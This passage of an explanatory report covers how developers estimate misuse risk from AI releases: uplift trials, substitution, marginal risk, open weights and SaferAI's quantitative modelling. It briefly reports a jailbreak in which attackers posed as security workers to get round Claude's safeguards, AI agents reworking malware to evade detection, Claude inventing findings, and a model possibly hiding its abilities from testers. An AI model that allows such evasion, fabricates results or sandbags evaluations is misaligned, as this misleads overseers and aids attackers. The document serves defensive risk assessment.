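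Earlier studies gave mixed results. In one study listed by Vaccaro and colleagues, 15 teams planned biological attacks and U was 0.94. In another, 100 participants did related research tasks and U was 1.15. Neither effect was statistically significant. In Anthropic's trials of written plans for acquiring biological weapons, U was 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.7 for the smaller Sonnet 4, and the effect was significant only for Opus 4. Anthropic didn't publish the number of participants. These ratios aren't safely comparable, because one study measured how viable a plan was and another measured how accurate and complete the answers were. No study had participants carry out what they had written.

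### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the help language models give with written tasks leads to success in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

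The participants spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them techniques or gave them instructions for the tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, so they couldn't switch later to one that gave a more striking result.

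That measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the first group would have given it the higher rate.

Other results tended to favour the group with models, which had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and at 21 of these, more people with models than without completed the stage. They then combined all five tasks in a statistical analysis that they chose after seeing how few people had finished. It suggests that access to the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the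 models could plausibly have hindered people modestly, had no effect, or more than doubled their chance of success.

The trial was too small to decide between these. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish the core tasks. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. By a standard formula, a trial with such a low completion rate would need more than 400 people in each group to have that chance of detecting a doubling.

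Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that nobody should claim a model is safe just because a study found no significant difference. Researchers should first state how large an effect would worry them, then check whether the data exclude it. For a typical task in this trial, the interval excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase as their example of a worrying effect, but that threshold seems too lenient for a harm that could become an epidemic, where doubling the number of capable people would already be serious.

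The trial could overstate or understate the danger. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain everything, join the steps together and avoid attention. But the participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Two in five never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A more experienced user might have done better, although the participants who used the models most were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

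The models are also old, with most dating from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 arrived partway through the trial. Vaccaro and colleagues' list includes a virology task on which Anthropic reported a U of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. That looks like a rising trend, though Anthropic again didn't report the number of participants. The laboratory trial is still good evidence that test scores can exaggerate what beginners achieve in hands-on work, but it is weak evidence of how much today's models would help them.

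Large trials take months, so they will always lag behind new models. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running new trials when the predicted uplift passes a set threshold. That could work once there are many comparable trials, but there are few now, and the best of them showed a gap between benchmarks and human performance.

The hypothetical developer has an easier task than the biologists, because volunteers can attack a copy of a hospital network without endangering anyone. It could recruit both amateurs and professionals, and record whether they get in and how many hospitals each group can attack in a week.

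### What real attacks add

Real attackers are more motivated than volunteers, and they face the defences of real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions.

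The case is stronger evidence that AI increases the volume of attacks than that it makes attackers more skilled. The group was already well resourced and relied mostly on widely available tools, but AI let a few people run many intrusions at once. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its claims.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure is a share of the work, not of the harm. Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into with its own staff alone. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, and it published its account without an outside check. A company may have reasons to make such a case sound important, for example to promote its detection work, and reasons to play it down.

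The newer cases show criminals using similar methods. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a suspected member of the extortion group ShinyHunters who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. This makes the attack on the scheduling company more plausible, where one break-in would also affect many customers, in this case forty hospitals.

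Anthropic acknowledges that it chose its most notable cases and that they aren't typical, so it can't use them to calculate how often misuse happens. The cases also exclude attackers who avoided detection. In biology, reports of attempts are even weaker evidence of success. WDBO relays Anthropic's statement that it blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. This shows that people make worrying requests, but not that they could have made a weapon.

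### Safeguards and substitutes

After estimating what the model could do for attackers, the developer subtracts what its safeguards would prevent. It should do this separately for each class of actor, because a filter that stops most amateurs may only delay a state agency. In the espionage case, the attackers got round Claude's training by pretending to do legitimate security work, and Anthropic detected them only after the campaign had begun. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Detecting a campaign after it has begun limits the damage but does not prevent the first intrusions.

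Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and points to their safeguards as an explanation. That is encouraging, though some misuse may have gone undetected. The attackers in its report used weaker models, which suggests that attackers could still get help from those models if access to the strongest ones were restricted.

An attacker whom one developer turns away can try another. Suppose that, if the model were open to everyone, criminals would use it for 15 break-ins a year. Without it, they could carry out 10 of those 15 with a rival's model. The developer adds restrictions that stop 60 per cent of the misuse, which leaves 6 break-ins with its own model. The other 9 seem to have gone. But two-thirds of them are still possible with the rival's model, so another 6 happen anyway:

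| Choice | Break-ins with this model | Break-ins with the rival's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Restricted release | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Unrestricted release | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The restrictions prevent three break-ins, although the developer would count nine from its own records. (All these figures are invented.) If the rival also tightened its access, the same restrictions would prevent more break-ins. Developers therefore have a reason to share information about the users they ban.

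### Attackers respond to defences

Substitution is one case of a general problem. Attackers, unlike storms, may change their plans in response to defences. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised a formula that American officials used to assess terrorism risk, which multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence. The formula treats threat as a fixed number, but Cox argued that the probability of an attack depends partly on how vulnerable the target is, because attackers choose where to strike.

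A small example shows how misleading a fixed number can be. An attacker will strike one of two hospitals. A successful attack costs 10 at the first and 8 at the second, and would succeed half the time at either. Analysts put the probability of an attack at 0.9 for the first hospital and 0.1 for the second. The expected loss is:

0.9 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 8 = 4.9

Better security at the first hospital now cuts the attacker's chance of success there to 0.1. If the attack probabilities stay the same, the expected loss falls to:

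0.9 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 8 = 1.3

But an attacker who notices the change will do better at the second hospital, where the expected damage is 4 instead of 1. If the attacker switches, the expected loss is:

1 × 0.5 × 8 = 4

The security work still helps, but it reduces the loss by 0.9 rather than 3.6. The defenders could have used the same effort better. They cut the chance of success by 0.4 at one hospital. If they could divide that reduction between the two hospitals, lowering the chance to about 0.27 at the first and about 0.33 at the second, the attacker could expect to cause a loss of only 2.7 at either.

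In 2011 Gerald Brown and Cox extended the criticism by arguing that an attacker acts on information the analyst doesn't have and may also learn from the analyst's work. If the defenders publish a ranking of risks or protect targets according to it, the attacker can work out which attacks they consider unlikely and choose one of those, which makes the ranking wrong.

Supporters of probabilistic methods replied that an attack probability can still express an analyst's uncertainty about what an attacker will choose. That is reasonable if the analyst revises the probability whenever the defences change. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out in 2009, gives a procedure for this. The defender models the attacker's decision, including what the attacker wants and believes, and assigns probabilities to the uncertain parts. The defender then uses the model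 to estimate how likely each attack is under each possible defence.

If the defenders in the example think there is a 70 per cent chance that the attacker will notice the better security and switch, the expected loss is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1.3 = 3.19. This approach avoids assuming either that attackers never adapt or that they always choose perfectly. However, its accuracy depends on how well defenders understand the attacker, and they know least about the capable states in OC4 and OC5. RAND likewise found that experts disagreed much more about what those attackers could do than about what the lower classes could do.

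How readily attackers switch targets depends on their aims. A ransomware gang can attack any hospital that will pay, so protecting one may just move the attack to another. A spy who wants one minister's medical records will keep trying the hospital that holds them. AI also shortens the time an attacker needs to adapt. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, altered the malware until it was no longer detected. A defence that a hospital expects to last six months could fail within days.

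Option C therefore needs more than a fixed list of restricted features. After each new restriction, the invented developer should look for misuse in the remaining features and ask other companies what misuse they are seeing. It should also consider how much to publish, because a detailed account of the misuse it can detect helps outsiders check its work but also shows attackers what to avoid.

### The dispute over marginal risk

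Marginal risk is the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what criminals could already do with substitutes. If they could do the same harm without the model, withholding it would lose its benefits without protecting anyone. A developer that measures only the change caused by release does not take the blame for every cyberattack, or take credit for a restriction that only moves attackers elsewhere. It is hard to see what else a developer should compare when choosing between Options A, B and C.

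Critics object that small additions build up while the baseline drifts, as they did over six releases in the earlier example. The problem is harder when each addition is zero. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and releasing either or both would enable 10 extra break-ins a year. Each developer expects the other to release and correctly calculates that its own release adds nothing. Both release, and the 10 extra break-ins a year appear in neither developer's assessment.

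Both calculations correctly measure what one developer can change alone, since neither developer can prevent the break-ins if its rival goes ahead. A government that can set rules for both developers faces a different choice, because it can prevent all 10. A hospital deciding how much to spend on security also needs the total, because it has to survive every attack regardless of which model helped.

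An assessment should therefore report two figures. The first compares the risk of misuse with and without this release, using the best estimate of what rivals will do. The second compares the total expected risk with a fixed baseline. If the first is small but the second keeps growing, the developer has good grounds to seek an agreement with its rivals or ask for regulation, and it shouldn't take the small figure as proof that the situation is safe.

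For the first figure, the developer should also count a substitute only if there is evidence that the attacker in question could obtain and use it. A rival's model may score as well on a benchmark and still be slower, more expensive or harder to use. For example, a model that a state agency could adapt over several months should not count as a substitute when the attacker is a teenager with a laptop.

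### Publishing the weights

The dispute is sharpest over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Under Option B, the invented developer would offer every feature to the public but keep the weights, so it could still watch for misuse and close accounts. If it published the weights, it could do neither, and users could remove the safeguards, train the model further and run it unobserved. Anthropic could describe its espionage case because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, the model's developer would probably have learned nothing about the attack.

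Publication also has benefits. A hospital that is not allowed to send its data to an outside company could run the model itself. Independent researchers could study it, and small security firms could adapt it without depending on one supplier.

On the marginal view, the case for publishing a model depends on what people can already download. A new model gives attackers little extra help if an equally capable one is public and its safeguards are easy to remove. If nothing comparable is public, publishing gives them a new tool, though the added harm might be temporary. Suppose publishing would enable 10 extra break-ins a month, and an equally capable open-weight model will appear in six months whatever the developer does. Publishing now then adds about 60 break-ins, because after six months attackers would have had the same help anyway.

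A critic who looks at the total would reply that those six months are valuable because hospitals could use them to repair their software, with help from the vetted users in Option A. The assumption that an equal model will appear regardless may be false, and it is convenient for anyone who wants to publish. Rivals may publish sooner because the developer did, or build their next model from the released weights. Each further release also gives attackers another model to adapt, which may be cheaper to run or better at a particular task even if its overall scores are no higher.

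For the hypothetical developer, the two views currently agree. Its model is exceptional, so publishing the weights would add a lot on either measure. The views will diverge once a comparable model is public, because the marginal figure will fall, possibly to almost nothing, while the total stays high. The developer could then reasonably publish if the benefits to defenders were large, but it should first test the model in the form an attacker would have, including after further training on attacks. It would also have to accept that it could not undo the decision, whatever trigger was later met.

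## Estimating how likely and how large the harm is

The invented developer now has a list of harm pathways, test results for its model and descriptions of the people who might misuse it. It still can't tell whether a full release would cost hospitals slightly more each year or several times as much. Quantitative risk modelling tackles this by breaking a pathway into parts that people can estimate and then combining the estimates. (All figures for the hospital case are invented.)

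### Trees and networks

An event tree begins with one event and branches wherever things could go either way. Suppose a criminal group tries to attack a hospital. It has a 40 per cent chance of getting into the network and, once in, a 50 per cent chance of gaining control of the records system. Staff then have a 50 per cent chance of stopping it in time. If they fail, there is a 20 per cent chance that the hospital can restore its records from backups. The attempt can end in five ways:

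| How the attempt ends | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The group never gets in | 1 − 0.4 | 0.60 |
| It gets in but doesn't gain control of the records | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| It gains control, but staff stop it in time | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Staff fail to stop it, but the backups work | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.02 |
| The records system stays down | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.08 |

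A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a harm back to its causes. AND gates join causes that must all occur, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. OR gates join causes of which one is enough, and the probability that at least one occurs is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

The group might get in through the hospital's own software, with probability 0.25, or through one of its suppliers, with probability 0.2. If it can try both, its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4, the figure at the start of the event tree. Murray and colleagues add a CHOICE gate for cases where trying one route rules out the other, perhaps because a failed attempt would raise the alarm. A group that had to choose would have at most a 0.25 chance of getting in.

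This arithmetic goes wrong if the analyst treats steps as independent when they aren't. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance that all four succeed is about 6 per cent (0.5⁴) if the steps are independent, but 50 per cent if a single factor makes them all succeed or all fail.

A Bayesian network can represent the cases in between. It is a diagram in which arrows join events, and the probability of each event depends on the events that point to it. For the four-step attack, an analyst could add the quality of the hospital's security as a common cause. If half of hospitals have good security, and each step works 20 per cent of the time against them and 80 per cent of the time against the rest, each step still succeeds half the time overall. But all four steps now succeed in (0.2⁴ + 0.8⁴) / 2, or about 21 per cent, of attempts. The analyst can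 also update the network with new evidence. Once the group has completed the first step, the chance that it is attacking a badly protected hospital rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and its chance of succeeding at the second step rises from 50 to 68 per cent.

Murray and colleagues build Bayesian networks with small trees inside them. Instead of drawing every common cause, they ask experts how likely each step is to succeed given that the attacker has got that far. In the example, the right answers would be 50, 68, 76 and 79 per cent, and their product is again 21 per cent. The method therefore accounts for dependence between steps, provided that experts can judge it in their heads. It doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues expect more people to try when success becomes more likely.

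They also leave out what modellers call a leak term, a small probability for causes that nobody put in the diagram. It serves the same purpose as the line Kaplan and Garrick added for unimagined events. Leaving it out keeps the model simple, but the estimate will be too low if attackers have a route nobody thought of.

### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. The method they published in December 2025 has six steps:

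1. **Choose the pathways.** The analysts select a varied handful of combinations of attacker, target and type of attack.
2. **Break each pathway into parameters.** For misuse there are four: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The analysts then divide the chance of success into the steps of the attack.
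3. **Set the baseline.** They estimate every parameter for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI, using past incidents and crime statistics.
4. **Pick indicators.** They look for measurable results, such as benchmark scores, that bear on each parameter.
5. **Map the indicators to the parameters.** Experts estimate what each parameter would be if attackers had a model with a given score.
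6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer simulation turns the experts' ranges into a range for the total harm.

In the second step, the analysts must decide how finely to divide the attack. Small parts are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But an expert who estimates the overall chance of getting into a network can draw on everything they know about break-ins, whereas any list of routes will miss some. Experts may also picture different methods when they estimate the same small part, and the combined result may then not match any possible attack.

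Domain experts review each baseline. To test this review, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities. They had falsified three of them, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test was very small. Reviewers who see a finished model may also keep their own estimates too close to its figures.

Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks as indicators because, unlike uplift trials, they are cheap and anyone can run them again on a new model. But a benchmark may have little to do with the parameter it is meant to help estimate. For example, the SaferAI team found no suitable test of an AI system's ability to deceive hospital staff, so they had to infer it from software puzzles.

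The fifth step extends the method to future models. Experts consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they assume that it is the hardest task a model can reliably solve and estimate the parameter for attackers with full access to that model. These estimates form a curve that relates benchmark scores to risk, so a developer can look up the estimate for a new model as soon as it has a score.

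### Getting numbers from experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates, and the uncertainty around them, from people who know a field. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. **Investigate:** each expert studies the evidence and makes a first estimate alone.
2. **Discuss:** the experts compare their estimates and reasons.
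3. **Estimate:** each expert privately makes a second estimate, which may differ from the first.
4. **Aggregate:** the analysts combine the second set of estimates.

For each parameter, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Asking for the extremes makes people consider how they might be wrong, which reduces overconfidence. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, question the experts' reasoning during the discussion.

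In the hospital case, the developer might ask three experts how many attacks a year a criminal group would attempt with the model. They first answer 2, 3 and 15. In the discussion, they discover that the third expert counted every automatic scan of a hospital's network as an attempt. Their second estimates are 2, 3 and 4, which average 3. If the developer had averaged the first answers, it would have used 6.7 and more than doubled its estimate of the harm because one expert misunderstood the word "attempt".

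The discussion can also make the estimates worse if the experts defer to a confident colleague. Making the second estimate in private reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Experts who learned from the same few incidents may agree before they meet.

### The hospital case in numbers

Suppose the developer has estimates for all four parameters, both for the baseline and for a full public release (Option B):

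| Parameter | Baseline | With the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 | × 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.08 | 0.144 | × 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | × 1.2 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$16 million** | **$62.2 million** | **× 3.9** |

The chance of success comes from the event tree. The model doubles the group's chance of getting in through the hospital's own software, from 0.25 to 0.5, but doesn't help it get in through suppliers, so the overall chance of getting in rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The model also raises the chance of gaining control of the records from 0.5 to 0.6. The probabilities of the other steps stay the same, so the chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.144.

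The expected loss almost quadruples, although no parameter doubles, because the four increases multiply (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.8 × 1.2 ≈ 3.9). The marginal risk is $46.2 million a year, nearly three times the baseline. An assessor who looked at the increases separately might call each one modest and wrongly conclude that the model adds little risk.

The developer can also work out which increase matters most. Murray and colleagues calculate each parameter's share by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The chance of success accounts for ln 1.8 / ln 3.9, or about 43 per cent, more frequent attempts for 30 per cent, and the other two parameters for about 13 per cent each. If the restrictions under Option C kept the chance of success at its baseline level, the expected loss would fall from $62.2 million to $34.6 million. That is still more than double the baseline, because the model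 would continue to help criminals in other ways.

So far each parameter has had a single value, but experts give ranges, and the ranges are often lopsided. An expert might think that a successful attack would most likely cost $0.8 million but could cost anything from $0.4 million to $3.6 million. For quantities like this, Murray and colleagues use a bell-like curve called a PERT distribution. If a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest, its mean is:

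mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Here the mean is (0.4 + 3.2 + 3.6) / 6 = $1.2 million, 50% more than the best guess. A developer that multiplied best guesses would leave out much of the loss from rare, very expensive attacks.

Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges by drawing a random value for each parameter from an expert's range, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each round from the same expert, so that they don't combine one expert's high value for one parameter with another expert's low value for a related parameter.

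A simpler calculation approximates the result. Suppose the developer is 90 per cent confident that each parameter is within a factor of two of the truth. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the total will be within a factor of about four, from $16 million to $249 million. If the errors all go the same way because they share one mistaken belief as their cause, the total could be wrong by a factor of 2⁴ = 16, from $4 million to almost $1 billion. Even the narrower range starts at the baseline, so the developer couldn't rule out that the release adds nothing.

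### What SaferAI's cyber study found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine pathways, which range from fraudulent emails by amateurs to espionage by a leading state and include ransomware attacks and the sabotage of power networks. It measured harm in dollars and used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench consists of real flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

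The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated the effect of AI on one pathway, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. That pathway alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight pathways, the team used five copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as simulated experts, each instructed to answer as a different kind of security specialist. One human expert checked the simulated experts' figures for implausible values.

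AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine pathways. The largest increase was for fraudulent emails, because models could already research victims and write convincing messages. The estimated harm was significantly higher still for a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The study found no sign that AI consistently helps weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The main cause of the increase varied by pathway, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts thought that the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would limit that number.

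In the other two pathways, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, the estimated harm fell. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrower, more even ones. In the hospital case, an expert who kept the best guess for damage at $0.8 million but changed the range from $0.4–3.6 million to $0.6–1.0 million would lower the mean from $1.2 million to $0.8 million. The estimated harm would drop by a third even though the expert still expected the typical attack to do the same damage. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hindered attackers.

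The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because probabilities can't exceed one and quantities have no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. One expert gave a figure one third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. Experts whose estimates are far from the others' have reason to give wider ranges, but some did this consistently and others hardly at all.

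On the one pathway that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These errors compound when quantities are multiplied. If three quantities are each 70 per cent too low, their product is only 2.7 per cent (0.3³) of the correct value. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in places more than ten times as large as the simulated one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated figures may be systematically too low, which would affect eight of their nine pathways. Nobody knows the true values, so the nine human experts' estimates could also be too high.

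The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't improve, which makes the harm look larger. But it leaves out entirely new kinds of attack and doesn't model extreme losses separately, which makes the harm look smaller. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, though they think the results can help set priorities. Results that depend on simulated experts need care even for setting priorities, because the shape of the experts' ranges was enough to turn an increase into a decrease.

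The study's estimates for current AI are also out of date. They are based on a model that solves 55 per cent of Cybench, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and a system that solves 12.5 per cent of BountyBench, as one of OpenAI's did. Since then, models have taken over entire simulated networks, even the hardened Zero Energy range. For models that strong, the estimates for a system that solves every benchmark task are probably a better guide, even though the human experts were least certain about them. The mapping also stops at that level, so it can't distinguish a model that only just solves every task from a far more capable one.

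### What 272 experts said about catastrophe

SaferAI's method estimates narrow pathways, while other researchers ask experts directly about broad categories of risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons in between. The survey ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

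For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. The average was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18 per cent for the concentration of power. With pragmatic and cost-effective measures, it stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and was at least 5 per cent for all 24.

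These figures use the study's broad definition of a catastrophe, which is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy or privacy. An expert could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe while expecting nobody to die. The financial threshold is also much lower than the one for deaths. American regulators commonly value a life at $10 million or more when they weigh up safety rules, so a million deaths would be equivalent to at least $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars by some estimates. If it costs $300 billion a year, AI would need to add only 7 per cent to that for the extra losses to exceed $100 billion over five years.

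The scale also has a gap between the level that ends at $10 billion and the "catastrophic" level above it, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round up or down. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm at each level may not be equally bad, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10 per cent.

Averages can also hide disagreement. Suppose eight experts give a catastrophe a 5 per cent chance and two give it 80 per cent. The average is 20 per cent, which none of them chose. Saeri and colleagues, who had between 34 and 163 people rate each risk, found that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They describe the averages as summaries of belief, not as frequencies checked against events.

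Readers also can't add up the 18 risks to get the overall chance of a catastrophe. If each had exactly a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If either all of them happened or none did, it would be 10 per cent. The experts didn't estimate the combined chance, and the categories overlap. For example, a large attack with AI-designed malware could count under both dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks.

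The choice of experts also affects the estimates. Specialists in AI risk who volunteer for a survey about it may be more worried than other experts. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the estimates for catastrophe by 2030 were only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn that the comparison is difficult, because the tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths.

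Forecasters with lower estimates of harm haven't necessarily been better judges of AI. The institute later checked some of the predictions participants had made in 2022. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard that month. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. This weakens the case for dismissing the experts' higher estimates of harm because superforecasters disagree. It doesn't prove that their harm estimates were also too low, since harm depends on attackers and defences as well as on AI's capabilities.

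The invented developer can best use the survey to decide which pathways to model. Even then, the order of the top five risks means little because their average severity scores all fall between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. A 21 per cent chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks covers every AI system in the world over five years, so the developer can't use it to estimate how much risk one release would add.

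### Point estimates, ranges and bands

An assessor can report the same estimate in several forms. For the hospital case, with the model on full release, they would look like this:

| Form | Expected loss per year | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | $62.2 million | Easy to compare with other options | Looks more certain than it is |
| Range | $16–249 million, with 90 per cent confidence | Shows how wrong the estimate could be | Readers may choose the end that suits them |
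| Order-of-magnitude band | $10–100 million | Experts can agree on it quickly | Hides changes within the band |

In Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, as Murray and colleagues describe it, assessors place a risk on a ten-level scale that combines the severity of the harm with broad bands of likelihood. To estimate the likelihood, they multiply the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows. This takes far less work than estimating every step of an attack, and experts don't have to choose between 2 and 3 per cent when they have no basis for doing so.

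Bands work well when the possible values span several orders of magnitude, as they might for an AI-assisted epidemic. They are too coarse for the hospital case, because the baseline of $16 million and the estimate of $62.2 million fall in the same band, which would hide a nearly fourfold increase. Yet a small rise from $95 million to $105 million would move the risk up a band. The developer could use bands to sort its full list of pathways and estimate detailed ranges only for the few that might change its decision.

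### The dispute over numbers

Opponents of quantification object first to false precision. The figure "$62.2 million" is the product of four guesses, though it looks like a measurement. Giving a range helps only if it reflects the actual uncertainty, and experts can judge ranges as badly as they judge best guesses. People also tend to repeat a report's figures without the warnings that came with them.

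The lack of data for checking the estimates is a more serious problem. Nobody has records that connect a score on a security puzzle with the number of hospitals that criminals break into. SaferAI compared human experts with simulated ones and one benchmark with another, but Murray and colleagues concede that two methods can agree and both be wrong. A single mistake can also affect every estimate. If testers failed to bring out a model's full ability, or the model hid it, its benchmark score would be too low, and so would the estimated risk in every pathway.

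Supporters reply that verbal judgements have the same weaknesses, but that they are harder to see. Two advisers might agree that the model would lead to "significantly more" attacks when one means 20 per cent more and the other means five times as many. They would discover the difference only by writing down numbers, and could then argue about the reasons for it. Murray and colleagues publish their figures partly so that other experts can say exactly which ones they reject.

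People can also learn from numerical predictions that turn out to be wrong. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and lock a victim's data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. They also plan to record predictions before uplift trials, which would be a cleaner test because a trial has a control group. Outside a trial, AI, defences and criminal habits all change at once, so a rise in attacks wouldn't prove the model right, and a flat trend might only mean that defences had improved.

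The critics are right about today's figures, because an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of four, or sixteen, can't show that a risk is below a fixed limit unless the estimate is far below that limit. But comparisons between options are often more reliable than the totals, because the same error affects both sides. For example, if there are 50 criminal groups at baseline instead of 100, and the model still increases their number by a fifth, the expected losses with and without the model both halve and their ratio stays at 3.9.

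The developer can also use the model to find which uncertainty matters to the decision. Suppose a full release would save defenders $30 million a year by helping them repair flaws. That is less than the extra loss of $46.2 million, but the loss is proportional to the number of groups, so the release would break even at about 65 groups in the baseline. The developer therefore needs to know whether the true number could be below 65, but not whether it is 100 or 140. It can ask the police and security companies whether the number could be that low before it spends another month refining its estimate of the damage.

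## Ethical evaluation: who bears the risk and whether it is acceptable

Suppose the invented developer accepts the estimate that a full release would add about $46 million a year to expected losses from cyberattacks. It knows roughly how much harm to expect, but not who will suffer it, whether those people agreed to the risk, or what they will get in return. An ethical evaluation covers these questions and whether the risk is acceptable. This is different from testing the model's own moral answers, because a model could discuss ethics thoughtfully and still help a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

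### From a list of people to a decision

The review has six steps:

1. List everyone the release could affect, including people who will never use the model.
2. Name the interests and rights at stake for each group.
3. Work out who gains and who loses.
4. Consult the people affected.
5. Judge whether the developer may impose the risk on them.
6. Set conditions for going ahead, and record any dissent.

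Developers know their customers, so they tend to overlook everyone else. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026) summarises a classification that can help with the first step. It separates harms to the person using an assistant, such as emotional dependence, from harms to society, such as job losses and unequal access. For the invented case, the first three steps might produce a table like this:

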